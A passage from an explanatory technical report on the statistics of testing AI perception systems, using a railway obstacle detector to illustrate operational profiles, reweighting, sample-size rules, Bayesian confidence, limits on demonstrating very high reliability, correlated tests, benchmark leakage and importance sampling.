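The resulting dependency is usually too strict, since some mornings are warm and some afternoons are cold. Wiesbrock therefore adds noise by numbering the classes of each attribute in order and giving each pair of classes $i$ and $j$ the weight $e^{-\beta(i-j)^2}$, which is smaller the further apart they are. The software then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the table until the marginals are right again. A large $\beta$ gives a tight dependency, and $\beta = 0$ gives none.

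For example, suppose 30% of track sections belong to high-speed lines and 40% of all sections are straight. High-speed lines tend to be straighter.

| Share of all sections | Independent ($\beta=0$) | Noisy ($\beta=1$) | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed, straight | 12% | 21.7% | 30% |
| High-speed, curved | 18% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Other, straight | 28% | 18.3% | 10% |
| Other, curved | 42% | 51.7% | 60% |

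In every column, 30% of sections are high-speed and 40% are straight. The software completes the Bayesian network by sorting the attributes so that each comes after those it depends on, and calculating the conditional tables from the joint distributions. At $\beta=1$, for example, 8.3/30, or 28%, of high-speed sections are curved. The software produces all the tables that were too laborious to write by hand, and can recalculate them whenever a class changes.

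Some conditions, such as the position of the sun, temperature and wind, seem to depend on one another in a circle, which a Bayesian network does not allow. Wiesbrock breaks the circle by adding a common cause, the time of day, with an arrow to each condition.

The method saves work by assuming part of the joint distribution. For two attributes with five and seven classes, the marginals leave 24 numbers of that distribution undetermined, and the modeller sets all of them by choosing a curve and a noise level. Wiesbrock suggests choosing $\beta$ to match the correlation in real records. This is sensible, but one correlation cannot confirm 24 numbers, so a tester should directly check any combination that is both dangerous and plausible, such as fog in darkness.

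### A randomly drawn railway line

Wiesbrock's main example is a model for testing automatic trains. It begins with the type of line, which has a probability of 0.1 of being urban and 0.4 of being freight. A track has three to seven sections, with each number equally likely, and every section has a length, a curvature and a direction. Left and right each have a probability of 0.5 because trains run both ways. Length and curvature depend on the type of line, so high-speed lines mostly get long sections with gentle curves and urban lines get short sections with sharp ones.

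The software draws a test case by working down the network. It might pick a regional line with five sections, the first short and curving left. It then draws an actual length from the range that "short" stands for, with every value equally likely. The uniformity hypothesis justifies this step, because if all lengths in the class have the same failure probability, it does not matter which one the software picks. Finally, it joins the sections with smooth transition curves and adds weather, signals, stations, woods and roads with moving cars.

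The probabilities are mostly illustrative, and the model leaves out some dependencies that would matter in a real test. For example, the crossing has no effect on cars' speeds in the model, although drivers usually slow down as they approach one. A research project used a rudimentary version of the method to generate simulated scenes for an obstacle detector. Wiesbrock says the next step is to try the method thoroughly on a concrete AI system and compare it with conventional methods, so there is not yet good evidence on how much the full method improves a test.

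### Finding the boundary in recorded data

Experts normally write the ODD early in development, when they may not know which combinations of conditions will occur. Christensen and colleagues derive it afterwards from records of operation. Each recorded state, such as a combination of speeds and distances, becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ that equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 further away. For any new state $x$, the method combines these functions into

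$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and counts $x$ as inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using records they had held back, so that only a chosen share of genuine states, such as 10%, should fall outside. If they know of states that do not belong, they narrow the nearby functions until those states are excluded.

The method was tested on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose operational design domain (ODD) was already known, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Over 99% of the validation states that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the 10% setting, it found only 59% of the states that belonged in the ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded states didn't cover large areas of the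 ODD.

A simpler approach is to draw the smallest shape without dents or holes around all the records. In a separate test, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the ODD and measured how often each method wrongly included states from that region. The simpler approach included 55% of them, while the new method included 4%, or 0.6% when given examples of excluded states.

The method gives the boundary of the ODD but no operational profile. It merges repeated records, so a state that occurred once has as much influence as one that occurred a thousand times. A tester who wants frequencies has to return to the original records. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the ODD will include unsafe conditions that were recorded and omit valid ones that were not. If a railway recorded its data in a winter without snow, the method would put snow outside the ODD, though trains would still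 run in snow.

### Checking the profile against the field

Records are also the best check on a profile that experts have written. Wiesbrock compares the profile's marginals with observed frequencies and its dependencies with observed correlations. If the records are less detailed than the model, for example because they use only the label "rain", the tester can merge the model's classes for light and heavy rain before comparing.

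It helps to know first which errors would matter. If $r$ is the share of rain and $n$ the share of night, the detector's overall miss rate in percent is

$$0.2 + 0.8r + 3.8n.$$

Shifting one percentage point of approaches from day to night adds 0.038 points to the miss rate, nearly five times as much as shifting one from day to rain. With rain at 20%, the detector reaches the 1% limit when 16.8% of approaches happen at night. The operator should therefore put most of the effort into measuring the share of approaches that happen at night.

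Suppose the operator's log for a year contains 400 obstacles, 60 of them at night. That is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 11.5% to 18.5% if the year was typical. The assumed share of 10% is clearly too low. The true share could still be above or below 16.8%, so the operator needs a longer log to show that the detector meets the claim.

The effect of a wrong profile is easy to calculate here because the miss rate in each condition is known. It can be harder to predict for other methods of estimating reliability. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego simulated programs with four standard software reliability models and found that errors in the estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile.

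### Reweighting existing results

When the profile changes, a tester can often keep the old results and reweight them. Suppose the tester ran 1,000 approaches in each condition and counted 2 misses by day, 10 in rain and 40 at night. The tester weights each result by the condition's share of use under the new profile, divided by its share of the test.

| | Misses | Weight, 70/20/10 | Weighted misses | Weight, 60/20/20 | Weighted misses |
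|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Rain | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Night | 40 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 24.0 |
| Total | 52 | | 22.2 | | 33.6 |

Dividing by 3,000 approaches gives 0.74% for the first profile and 1.12% for the second. Wiesbrock describes the general version, in which the old test cases have their own labels and the tester groups the model's classes to match them. He notes that the tester must also recalculate the statistical significance. One more daytime miss would raise the first result by 0.07 percentage points, because each daytime result counts 2.1 times.

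Large weights indicate that the old test matched the new use poorly. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, shows this for ordinary software. In his example, a small program has two branches of equal length. If 99% of the test runs took one branch and users later take both equally often, the upper bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold. If the tests had used both branches equally, the bound would have stayed the same however users behaved. Bishop calls such a test profile "fair" and shows that it should divide the runs among branches in proportion to their length. His calculation assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault. It does not transfer directly to a neural network, which has no comparable branches, but a tester can still apply the idea by giving every condition more than a handful of cases.

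Reweighting fails if a condition was never tested. If the old test included no night approaches, the weight for night would be 0.1 divided by zero, and more data from day and rain could not replace the missing results. The tester knows only that day and rain contribute 0.34 points to the overall miss rate. Night could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the total lies between 0.34% and 10.34%. A tester who ignored night and scaled the other two shares up to 100% would report 0.38%, which would be correct only for a line with no trains at night. Wiesbrock therefore requires test data for every class whose probability is not negligible.

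A less obvious problem arises if the conditions within a class have changed. If all the old night images come from stations and the new line is mostly open track, the old night results do not represent night conditions on the new line. Reweighting will not reveal this unless the old cases are labelled for lighting.

### Is a rough profile better than none?

Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real conditions is better than none. He relies on experiments from his 2024 paper with Großmann. One ran an object detector on test sets chosen by combinatorial testing, a standard method for ordinary software that includes every combination of two, three or four attributes at least once. Because this method ignores frequency, rare combinations appear about as often as common ones. The results did not reproduce the developer's figures, and the test sets became less like the original data as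 the method covered larger combinations.

The other experiment used a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians. The developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Test sets that treated all combinations equally gave a significantly different figure. Test sets with the right share of each attribute gave a much closer one, and it made little difference whether those shares came from the dataset or from web statistics and the researchers' own experience. Adding estimated dependencies brought the figure closer still.

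This gives limited support for using rough estimates. The researchers drew the test images from the network's own training data, so they showed that a better profile reproduces the developer's figure more closely. They did not compare any profile with pedestrians on a real street.

The train example also shows that the claim is not always true. A tester without a profile who uses equal numbers is in effect assuming that all conditions are equally common, and a bad guess at the shares can be less accurate than that assumption. If the true shares are 70/20/10 and the tester guesses 40/20/40, the result is 1.88%, which is further from the correct 0.74% than the 1.73% from equal numbers.

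A more accurate estimate can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the true shares are 60/20/20, so the detector misses 1.12% and should fail. A tester who believes the shares are 70/20/10 gets 0.74% and passes the detector. Equal numbers overstate the share of the hardest condition and give 1.73%, which is further from the true rate but leads the tester to correctly fail the detector.

A written profile is still worth having because other people can criticise and correct it. However, agreement between two testers who use the same profile does not show that the profile is right.

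### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to this is that an open environment contains things no one thought to list. A tarpaulin may blow onto the track, or a hot-air balloon may land on it. In Wiesbrock's model, anything with a probability of zero is outside the ODD, and the tester disregards it. If the ontology omits balloons, no test case will contain one, however many the tester draws.

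One option is to restrict the ODD. If the operator stopped automatic running at night, the miss rate in the example would fall to 0.38%, and uncertainty about the share of night running would no longer matter. This works for conditions that the operator can recognise in time, such as darkness or low visibility. The operator cannot keep tarpaulins off the line this way. The maker's claim does not cover tarpaulins, so missing one would not contradict the claim, but the train might still hit it. The detector's behaviour outside its ODD needs separate tests.

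Another option is to report a range over all plausible profiles. If rain makes up 15% to 25% of approaches and night 10% to 20%, the overall miss rate lies between 0.70% and 1.16%. This range includes the 1% limit, so a certifier should ask for better data on the profile before accepting the claim. *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes* (Weyns and Runeson, 2007) gives a quick way to do a similar calculation for software, using a Markov model, in which the program moves between states with given probabilities. If nothing is known about the profile, the upper bound on the overall miss rate is the miss rate in the worst condition, here 4%. For some programs, Bishop similarly derives a maximum failure rate that holds for any profile. But these ranges cover only the conditions on the list.

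The tester can allow for the others by reserving some probability for an "unknown" class. Nobody can draw test cases from this class, so the cautious assumption is that the detector misses every obstacle in it. If a share $u$ of approaches is unknown and the rest follow the 70/20/10 profile, the miss rate in percent is

$$0.74(1-u) + 100u,$$

which reaches 1% when $u$ is about 0.26%, or one approach in 380. The detector therefore meets the claim only if unlisted cases are rarer than that.

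The operator can estimate $u$ by checking a random sample of logged obstacles and counting those that fit no class. If the sample contains about 1,140 obstacles and all of them fit a class, the operator can be 95% confident that $u$ is below 0.26%. The log must come from a source other than the detector, such as drivers' reports or track inspections, because a detector that misses an unfamiliar object will not record it.

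## Drawing test cases and deciding how many are enough

A tester who has an operational profile still has to pick individual approaches and decide how many to run. The example detector misses 0.2% of obstacles by day, 1% in rain and 4% at night. Its overall miss rate is 0.74%, which meets the claim of at most 1%. The tester does not know these rates, and many reasonable-looking tests would reject the detector.

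### Random, stratified and combinatorial selection

The simplest method is to draw every approach at random from the whole profile. If the profile is correct, the measured miss rate equals the true rate on average and the usual confidence intervals apply, even if nobody knows which conditions are difficult. With a true miss rate $p$ and $n$ tests, the variance of the estimate is $p(1-p)/n$, or $0.00735/n$ for this detector. A 95% interval of ±0.2 percentage points therefore requires about 7,050 approaches. Random selection may leave out a rare condition. If 0.5% of approaches involve a deer at night, 299 random approaches have a 22% chance of including none.

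In stratified selection, the tester fixes the number of tests in each condition, draws at random within it, and weights the results by the condition's share of use. If condition $h$ has share $W_h$, miss rate $p_h$ and $n_h$ tests, the variance is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

One more test in condition $h$ lowers the variance by about $W_h^2 p_h(1-p_h)/n_h^2$. If this reduction were larger at night than by day, the tester could lower the variance by moving a test from day to night. In the best split, no such move helps, so the reduction is about equal in every condition and $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$.

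| | Share of use | $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ | Product | Best share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 0.0447 | 0.0313 | 44% |
| Rain | 20% | 0.0995 | 0.0199 | 28% |
| Night | 10% | 0.1960 | 0.0196 | 28% |

The products add up to 0.0708. The variance is this sum squared, then divided by $n$, or $0.00501/n$. It is 32% lower than with random selection, so a margin of ±0.2 points requires about 4,810 approaches instead of 7,050.

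The best split depends on the miss rates, which the tester has to guess from a pilot test or an earlier release. If the detector missed 0.74% of obstacles in every condition, the 44/28/28 split would need 29% more tests than random selection. A tester who can't estimate the rates could split the tests in proportion to the profile, which guarantees some tests in every condition but saves less than 2%. Running the same number of tests in each condition would save 28% in this example, as long as the tester weights the results.

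Weighting also carries any error in the assumed shares into the result, and testing more approaches does not remove that error. A random sample of actual approaches on the line would not have this problem.

Combinatorial selection covers combinations of conditions with few tests. With three kinds of light, four of weather and five of obstacle, 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. This works well for ordinary software, where a fault that depends on two values usually shows up whenever they occur together. However, a detector that misses 20% of people in fog would pass a single test in fog 80% of the time. The share of misses in the 20 tests also doesn't estimate the miss rate on any real line, because the selection ignores how common each condition is. Testers can still use it before the statistical test to find combinations in which the detector always fails or for which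 nobody has any images, and keep the results out of the miss rate.

Other methods choose cases based on the network's internals, for example to activate as many of its units as possible. Wiesbrock accepts that these methods can reveal systematic errors, but says they do not show how well the system works in its ODD. He also criticises metamorphic testing, in which the tester alters existing images in ways that should not change the right answer. This saves labelling, but if the developer's images are biased, the altered ones will be too.

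### Passing with no misses

The smallest test that can support the claim is one in which the detector misses nothing. A detector with a miss rate of $p_0$ gets through $n$ independent approaches without a miss with probability $(1-p_0)^n$. For a confidence level $C$, this must be at most $1-C$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

At 95% confidence, this is roughly $3/p_0$, and a limit of 1% gives the 299 approaches of the earlier example.

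This rule protects the public from bad detectors but often fails good ones. The example detector meets the claim, yet its chance of completing 299 approaches without a miss is $0.9926^{299}$, or about 11%. Allowing some misses makes a good detector more likely to pass, but the tester then needs more approaches to keep the same protection.

| Misses allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.74% |
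|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 11% |
| 4 | 913 | over 99% | 52% | 20% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99% | 77% | 29% |

In each row, a detector that misses exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. The zero-failure test is a sensible choice for a detector whose miss rate is about a tenth of the claimed rate. A detector that misses 0.74% needs a much larger test.

### Planning for both kinds of error

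Wiesbrock gives two formulas for the number of tests. The first requires $n \ge (1.96/d)^2\hat{p}$ at 95% confidence, where $d$ is the chosen half-width of the confidence interval and $\hat{p}$ is the expected miss rate. The detector passes if its observed miss rate is below $p_0 - d$, where $p_0$ is the limit. For an expected rate of 0.74% and a limit of 1%, $d$ is 0.26 percentage points and $n$ is about 4,200. But the detector then has to score below 0.74% to pass, so if it performs as expected, it will fail about half the time.

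The second formula controls both errors. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of rejecting a good detector is $\alpha$ and the chance of accepting one at the limit $p_0$ is $\beta$, then

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha s + z_\beta s_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2.$$

Here $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $s_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$, and $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are values from the normal distribution, 1.645 for an error of 5%. With both errors at 5%, a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% needs about 3,130 approaches and passes with up to about 22 misses. At a true miss rate of 0.74%, it needs about 13,700 approaches and passes with up to about 118 misses. Most of the increase occurs because the formula divides by the square of the margin below the limit, which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.26 percentage points. A maker may find it cheaper to improve a marginal detector than to prove that it is good enough.

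Testers have to check which error each symbol stands for. Wiesbrock uses $\alpha$ for the risk of rejecting a good system. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on automated vehicles, Kalra and Paddock use it for the risk of concluding that a vehicle is better than human drivers when it is not. If a maker accepts a 20% risk of having a good detector rejected and the certifier allows only a 5% risk of accepting a bad one, the example needs about 8,200 approaches. A tester who swapped the two risks would run about 7,500 and accept one in five detectors with a miss rate of exactly 1%.

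### Stopping early

Sequential tests let a tester stop after a few hundred approaches, instead of running thousands, if the answer is already clear. The tester sets the stopping rule in advance. The best-known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, which compares two possible miss rates after every case. To tell a miss rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of each type of error, the tester adds $\ln(0.01/0.005) = 0.693$ to a running score for each miss and subtracts 0.00504 for each obstacle detected. The detector fails if the score reaches 2.94 and passes if it falls to −2.94.

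A detector with no misses passes after 585 approaches, and each miss adds about 139 more. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, the test takes about 1,700 approaches on average, compared with 3,130 for the fixed test, although some runs take longer than the fixed test. The test is a poor choice for the example detector, because 0.74% lies between the two rates and the detector would be about as likely to pass as to fail.

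Ordinary confidence levels assume a single analysis at a planned point, so they don't hold when a tester stops whenever the result looks good. Suppose a tester starts with the zero-failure test. If the detector fails, the tester carries on to the next pass mark, which is one miss in 473 cases, then two in 628, three in 773 and four in 913. A detector that misses exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of meeting any given mark, but about a 12% chance of meeting at least one of the five. Because the tester stops after a lucky stretch, later misses can't offset it, and an ordinary interval calculated at that point will be too favourable.

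It is worse if the tester discards each failed batch and draws a new 299 approaches, because the same detector then has a 40% chance of passing within ten batches. A certifier therefore needs to know the stopping rule and every batch the tester ran, including the discarded ones. Stopping rules seem to be underdeveloped for automated driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a call for firmer ones in tests that sample traffic scenarios.

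### Using evidence from before the test

Bayesian inference gives the probability that a particular detector is good, which the 95% in the tests so far does not. The inference requires a prior, a statement of how likely each miss rate was before the test.

Suppose a tester believes there is a 90% chance that the detector misses 0.1% of obstacles and a 10% chance that it misses just over 1%. The detector then gets through 83 approaches without a miss. The chance of this is $0.999^{83}$, or 92.0%, in the first case and $0.99^{83}$, or 43.4%, in the second. The probability that the detector is good is now

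$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.920}{0.9 \times 0.920 + 0.1 \times 0.434} = 0.95.$$

So 83 approaches give 95% confidence of the Bayesian kind, compared with 299 for the ordinary test.

Testers rarely have beliefs this precise, and a full prior may contain assumptions that nobody can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this worst prior always consists of two points. After a test without failures, one point is at the target and the other is just above the claimed limit, as in the example. The 83 approaches are therefore enough whatever else the tester believes. With a prior confidence of 50%, the tester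 needs 326 approaches, and with 10%, 569. No amount of testing supports a limit below 0.1%, because the tester has stated no belief about lower rates.

A single miss can cancel the advantage. The worst prior then places the 90% at the lowest miss rate anyone considers possible, because a miss is strong evidence against a detector that is nearly perfect. If that rate is 0.01%, the tester needs 539 approaches, compared with 473 under the ordinary rule. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatal road accidents. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that a vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. In another example, with a stricter limit and one death, the optimistic assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform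 prior, which treats all rates as equally likely.

The dispute is mainly about where a figure like 90% could come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the fraction of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of safety faults. They also point out that an automated vehicle may have a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already shown that a track record adds little confidence. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ and the assessor started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. It takes eight successes to reach 90%, and there is no agreed way to measure whether the ninth product is similar enough to the first eight.

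Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), however, argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that assessors can rarely be certain of a claim, so expert judgement will continue to play a role. Stating a prior at least lets other people challenge it. The maker of the train detector would struggle to find eight comparable detectors with confirmed miss rates below 0.1%, and a prior confidence of 50% saves no tests. A certifier could reasonably ask for the result with and without the prior, so that a second laboratory can see how much of the confidence came from the test.

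Software updates also weaken prior evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial solution. If version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no less safe, B needs about 19 million further miles, or about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

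An analysis that is cautious in one part can still give an over-optimistic result. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, can give an over-optimistic answer to another, such as what the average failure rate is. Salako and Muhammad similarly find that assessors who try to be conservative with logs that record failures but not their type can still make dangerously optimistic claims. The train operator's log should therefore record whether each error was a missed obstacle or a false alarm.

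### The limit for very reliable systems

The number of tests needed grows as the required failure rate falls, so some requirements are impractical to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a 10-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

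They also checked whether developers could reach the goal by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the goal, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failure is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. Someone who needs even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must essentially believe before the test that the system will run that long.

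Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

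Ten years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the first of these distances. But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and the calculation assumes a constant risk per mile, which can change with the software and the roads. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that Waymo updated its software during its earlier road tests.

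More common events are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles without failure would be enough to assess injury or crash rates. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, so chance alone would move it only between roughly 1.0 and 1.6. The study does not show how many of the remaining crashes would be fatal.

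A good average can hide conditions in which a system is dangerous. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US after repeated incidents in construction zones prompted California regulators to step in.

### Replies to the limit

The limit depends on the unit of exposure. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run quickly. In their example, if a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, partly because checking each answer takes time.

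An obstacle detector may qualify. Demonstrating the European railway target of fewer than $10^{-7}$ single-death accidents per hour would take about 30 million hours of accident-free running. If, as assumed earlier, trains meet a person once in 10,000 hours and every miss is fatal, the target allows the detector to miss one person in 1,000. About 3,000 approaches without a miss would support that miss rate. The operator still has to show that people appear no more than once in 10,000 hours and that the test approaches resemble real ones, but both are more feasible than 30 million hours of running.

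Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that the lowest failure probability a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. They rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can demonstrate a probability below $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt shifted to whether testers can trust the simulation and the judgement of right and wrong answers. Testers can also use importance sampling, which means choosing dangerous cases more often and weighting the results to correct for it.

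According to Littlewood and Strigini, some engineers think probabilities for design faults are a waste of effort and invite self-deception. Others say that since nobody can demonstrate $10^{-9}$, regulators are right to certify systems on the basis of good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the choice between these positions depends on which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. Their reply is convincing, but answering that question takes evidence, and they complain that after 20 years the industry had still not collected data on how well its recommended practices work.

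In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but he doubts that they always can. He also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

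If the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini think the authorities should either refuse the system or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. Salako and Muhammad describe work on a staged version of this for automated vehicles, in which a small early deployment limits the risk and its safe operation then provides evidence to support a larger one.

### When test cases are not independent

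All the formulas above count independent cases, and 300 approaches may contain much less information than 300 independent ones. Suppose a team records ten approaches on each of 30 nights, and the detector's results on any one night tend to be alike because the fog, the camera and the dummy are the same. With $m$ cases in each group and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number is about

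$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If results from the same night have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 approaches provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. If the detector always detected either all or none of the obstacles on a given night, they would provide only as much as 30, and a test without a miss would support an upper limit of 9.5% on the miss rate instead of 1%. Spreading the approaches over more nights is usually better than adding approaches on the same night.

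Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to allow for correlation between tests. They add a second unknown, the probability that the system fails again immediately after a failure. If this equals the ordinary failure probability, the tests behave as independent. Salako and Muhammad, who model successive decisions by a vehicle's safety monitor, say that independence is "only approximate, at best" and recommend checking how much the conclusion changes when independence is not assumed.

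Data leakage breaks a different kind of independence, between the test and the system. It happens when information about the test cases reaches the developers or the training data, as with the video frames and X-rays in TÜV Austria's examples. Language models are especially prone to leakage because their makers train them on huge collections of text, which may include published benchmarks and their answers. A model that has memorised the answers will score well on the benchmark and worse on new questions.

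Reusing test cases can cause a similar problem even if none of them enter the training data. Suppose a maker builds ten releases that all miss 0.74% of obstacles, and tests each on the same 1,000 approaches. Each release would miss 7.4 obstacles on average, but if the releases' errors are unrelated, there is a 78% chance that the best one will miss four or fewer. The maker would choose that release and report a miss rate of 0.4% or less, but it would still miss 0.74% of obstacles on new approaches. The same thing happens more gradually when developers adjust a system after each score.

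A withheld test set, which the developers never see, prevents the first kind of leakage and limits the second. On July 27, NIST (2026) announced a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers volunteer models. NIST runs every model in a closed environment on the same data, with the same metrics, and neither the data nor the models become public.

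AITE began with three image tasks, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*: interpreting measurements of quantum dots (641 trials), checking genetic variants (10,000) and looking for public safety emergencies in video frames (3,000). NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists scores for one example model, each with a 95% interval. The model's average error rate on the genetics task was 56.1% (54.9% to 57.2%), which is worse than the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Its cost score on the video task was 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104). This interval is wide for 3,000 trials, perhaps because one of the two kinds of error depended on few cases.

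A secret test set may still be unrepresentative. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. A withheld set can also become less useful as it is reused. NIST publishes the scores, so a developer who could submit many versions would learn something about the set from each one, like the maker with ten releases. An organiser can limit this by capping submissions and replacing cases regularly. For the train detector, the operator could withhold recordings from a recent year, use them once for each release, and then give them to the maker for training while collecting new ones.

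## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

If trains meet a person on the track once in 10,000 hours, as assumed earlier, a detector that misses 1% of these people misses one about every million hours. A tester who recorded ordinary train operation would spend almost all of that time filming empty track. With importance sampling, the tester can stage these encounters far more often than they occur, then weight the results to match their true frequency.

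Let $p(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in the operational profile, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on that case and 0 if it does not. The tester draws cases from another distribution, $q$, in which dangerous cases are more common. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability $P$ unchanged:

$$P=\sum_x f(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x).$$

The right-hand side is the average of $f(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$ over cases drawn from $q$. The tester can therefore estimate $P$ from $n$ such cases as

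$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If $q$ makes a case 100 times as common as it is in use, a failure on that case counts one hundredth as much.

The saving can be very large. In ordinary testing, the relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of the true value, is $\sqrt{(1-P)/(nP)}$. When $P$ is one in a million, reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million hours. If the tester runs only approaches to people, each miss has a weight of 1/10,000 and the relative standard error is $\sqrt{0.99/(0.01n)}$, which reaches 10% at 9,900 approaches. Either test produces about 100 misses. The second test relies on an accurate figure for how often people are on the track, and if that figure is 20% too low, the estimate of $P$ will also be 20% too low.

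Road tests could use the same weighting. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that testers can choose routes for their criticality, and suggests importance sampling to quantify the effect of that choice.

*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) points out that, in theory, there is a perfect $q$ for which the estimate has no variance. It contains only cases that fail, in proportion to how common they are in use. Every test would then fail with a weight of exactly $P$, so one test would be enough. Nobody can build this $q$ without already knowing $P$, but a practical $q$ should likewise favor cases that are both reasonably common and likely to fail.

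### When the test leaves out a way to fail

Suppose the detector also misses a fallen tree once in every million hours with no person present. The true rate is about two misses per million hours, but a tester who stages only approaches to people will estimate about one. More of these tests would narrow the confidence interval around half the true rate. The formula is right on average only if $q(x)>0$ for every case that can occur and in which the detector can fail. The tester can therefore leave out empty track, where there is nothing to miss, but has to include fallen trees.

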